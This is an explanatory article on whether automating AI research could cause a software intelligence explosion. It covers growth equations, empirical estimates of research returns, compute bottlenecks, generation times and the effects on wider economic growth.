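A company that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting CA for L gives

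dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ+φ)

According to Ord, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff did the same in 1985. With computing power fixed, the result is again the equation dA/dt = k A^r, with r equal to λ + φ. If λ + φ is above 1, efficiency grows explosively. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

This condition is much harder to meet than the one for an economy in which machines do everything, where growth explodes at any φ below 1 because extra output pays for extra machines. Here the number of chips is constant, so additional researchers can come only from better software. If λ is 1 and φ is −2, which is close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, the exponent is −1 and progress slows.

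The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both, λ is 0.6 and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

| | φ = 0.6 | φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Time for the first doubling | 11 months | 13 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3 months | 45 months |
| Efficiency after 5 years (start = 1) | about 370 | 14 |
| Singularity | after 7.2 years | none |

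In the first case each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and in the second 15% more.

Even below the threshold, AI researchers can speed up progress a great deal if computing power keeps growing. If computing power grows at rate n, efficiency grows in the long run at λn/(1 − λ − φ). With λ at 0.6 and φ at 0.2, that is 3n, compared with 0.75n if people do the research and their number grows at n.

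### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ) to see which side of the threshold AI software is on. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once, and it is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. (Ord writes r for the exponent λ + φ, but most other papers write r for the ratio.) The ratio for the whole economy is probably between 0.25 and 1.

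In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had their best data for Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved continuously since 2013. They measured efficiency by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of test games run each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives returns of 2.4. A statistical model that allowed for random jumps, such as the switch to a neural network in 2020, gave only 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and φ at 0.52.

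For each of four other kinds of software, they had only the average speed of improvement over a period of 4 to 21 years, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also compares the speed of software progress with the growth of the research field. One of its sources is an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to run a program of fixed quality fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. The paper concludes that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which would put the returns above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists that paper's range as 1 to 4, alongside estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

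| Estimate | Software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning by trial and error | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | – | 1–4 |
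| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The chess estimate, which is based on 255 measurements of efficiency, is the lowest. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise.

The larger problem is that counting researchers leaves out the computing power they used for experiments, which Erdil and colleagues give as an example of a missing input. Suppose efficiency grew at 30% a year, the number of researchers at 20% and computing power for experiments at 70%. Counting only researchers gives returns of 1.5. If both inputs matter equally, research effort grew at 45% and returns are only 0.67. Estimates based on the number of researchers are therefore probably too high, and correcting them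 might bring them below the threshold.

Erdil and colleagues found a related weakness in Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole US economy. They estimated returns of about 0.25, but could not reject that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity rise together so closely that 66 yearly observations are about as useful as three independent ones for estimating λ and φ separately.

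### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that software cannot replace the computing power that experiments use. If researchers and experiments are weak links for each other, research effort is

(½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where E is computing power for experiments and ρ is below zero. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited number of AI researchers raises research effort 32-fold and no further. Tom Davidson gives a similar figure, about 30, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With ρ at −0.65, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model, the limit is less than threefold.

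Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments of the same quality, E grows along with L and the limit disappears. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports contrary evidence that the algorithmic advances that help large models most also need the most computing power to discover and test. Running more experiments on small models may therefore not replace running them on large ones.

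Nobody has measured ρ well. Tadepalli cites estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that range from fixed proportions, where extra researchers add nothing without extra computing power, to easy substitution, where extra researchers can speed up progress without limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that a shortage of training data could also slow progress. Even a 30-fold speed-up would be enormous, so this objection is much stronger against a singularity than against a period of very fast progress.

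### Feedback through the wider economy

Computing power need not stay fixed, because better AI can earn money that pays for more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this as a second feedback loop that could relieve shortages of computing power and data. It lowers the threshold for an explosion. Suppose that C rises in proportion to A^e. Research labour, CA, is then proportional to A^(1+e), and the condition becomes

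λ(1 + e) + φ > 1

In the slower of the two cases above, with λ at 0.6 and φ at 0.2, growth would become explosive if e were above one third, meaning that each doubling of software efficiency led to at least 26% more computing power.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. Growth explodes if these spillovers, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

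This is much sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's model, which does not include fully automated software research. The simulation shows that an explosion doesn't require most of the economy to be automated first. But the six-year figure assumes that new chips, and the factories and power stations they require, can be built quickly enough to keep the second loop going.

### How long each round takes

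All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain went straight back into research. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before using it, which often takes months. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains. For example, if each round squares A and takes six months, A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in two years. A grows far faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

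A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Solomonoff imagined AIs that double the speed of computers, and with it their own speed, in each round. The first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so all the rounds together take four years, and speed then becomes infinite. If instead no round can be shorter than three months, speed after four years is 32 times its starting value, and from then on it grows at a constant rate of 16-fold a year. There is also no singularity if the rounds shrink too slowly. For example, if they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length is infinite.

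Eth and Davidson argue that AI could also shorten training runs, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects growth to speed up as machines replace people, continue at a fast exponential rate, and then level off. Rising growth rates are therefore not evidence of an approaching singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Ord also points out that AI research could become dangerously fast without explosive growth, because a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

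### Efficiency and capability

The substitution L = CA assumes that enough copies of a weak AI can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli remarks that, by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students could outperform one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli therefore models efficiency separately from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

A software intelligence explosion then has to meet two conditions. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Each condition requires a ratio to exceed 1:

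efficiency returns = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research effort)

capability returns = (rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − ε) × growth of research effort)

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The first ratio is the same measure of returns as before. The second shows how fast automation has to proceed when people still do part of the work. If AI could do every task, only the first condition would matter.

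Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in natural logarithms. Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year on the same scale, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Tadepalli infers capability from "time horizons" because nobody publishes a list of which research tasks AI can do. The evaluator METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. Counting only the 46% of the trend that comes from software gives capability returns of about 3.5.

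| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out computing power for experiments.

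Efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. One estimate, based on the falling price of running models of equal quality, is 1.17 a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated only 0.09, which would reduce efficiency returns to about 0.1. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains depended on using the innovations in larger models. If they are right, much past software progress required growing computing power, which a software explosion would by definition not have.

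### What AI companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI has sped up their research. Tadepalli points out that the two companies publish different statistics, and that it is unclear whether these are the right ones for predicting an explosion. In a 2026 study for Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time they took, and rated how automated each one was. They published only totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings for individual tasks.

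AI's share of research work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose AI could do a quarter of the work alone, in unlimited amounts, and everyone moved to the remaining tasks. Research effort would roughly double in Tadepalli's model, but it would rise by only a third if tasks had to stay in fixed proportions. The actual gain would presumably be smaller, because supervision takes time and computing power is limited.

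The trend in AI's share of the work is more informative than its level. If AI went from doing none of the work to doing a quarter of it in six months, people's share would be shrinking at a rate of about 0.6 a year, less than a quarter of the rate Tadepalli infers from time horizons. Using that slower rate in Tadepalli's formula lowers capability returns from about 3.5 to 0.8, below the threshold of 1. To keep returns above that threshold, people's share would have to halve about every 11 months.

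Because efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, Tadepalli calls for better measurements of it in the most advanced models. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. But he warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the growth equation, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth now.

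### From AI research to economic growth

Faster AI research does not immediately make the economy grow faster, because A in these equations is the efficiency of AI software, not the productivity of the economy. If AI software became 1,000 times as efficient overnight, companies could run 1,000 times as many AI workers on existing chips, but only for tasks that AI can do. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, even unlimited cognitive work raises output by only 19% to 48%. Spread over ten years, that gain adds 1.8 to 4 percentage points to annual growth, and then the boost ends.

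Growth would stay high only if AI research also produced machines that could do the remaining physical work. Software can help design robots, chips and power stations, but companies still have to test and build them. AI research could therefore be several times faster for some years before economic growth changed by more than a few percentage points.
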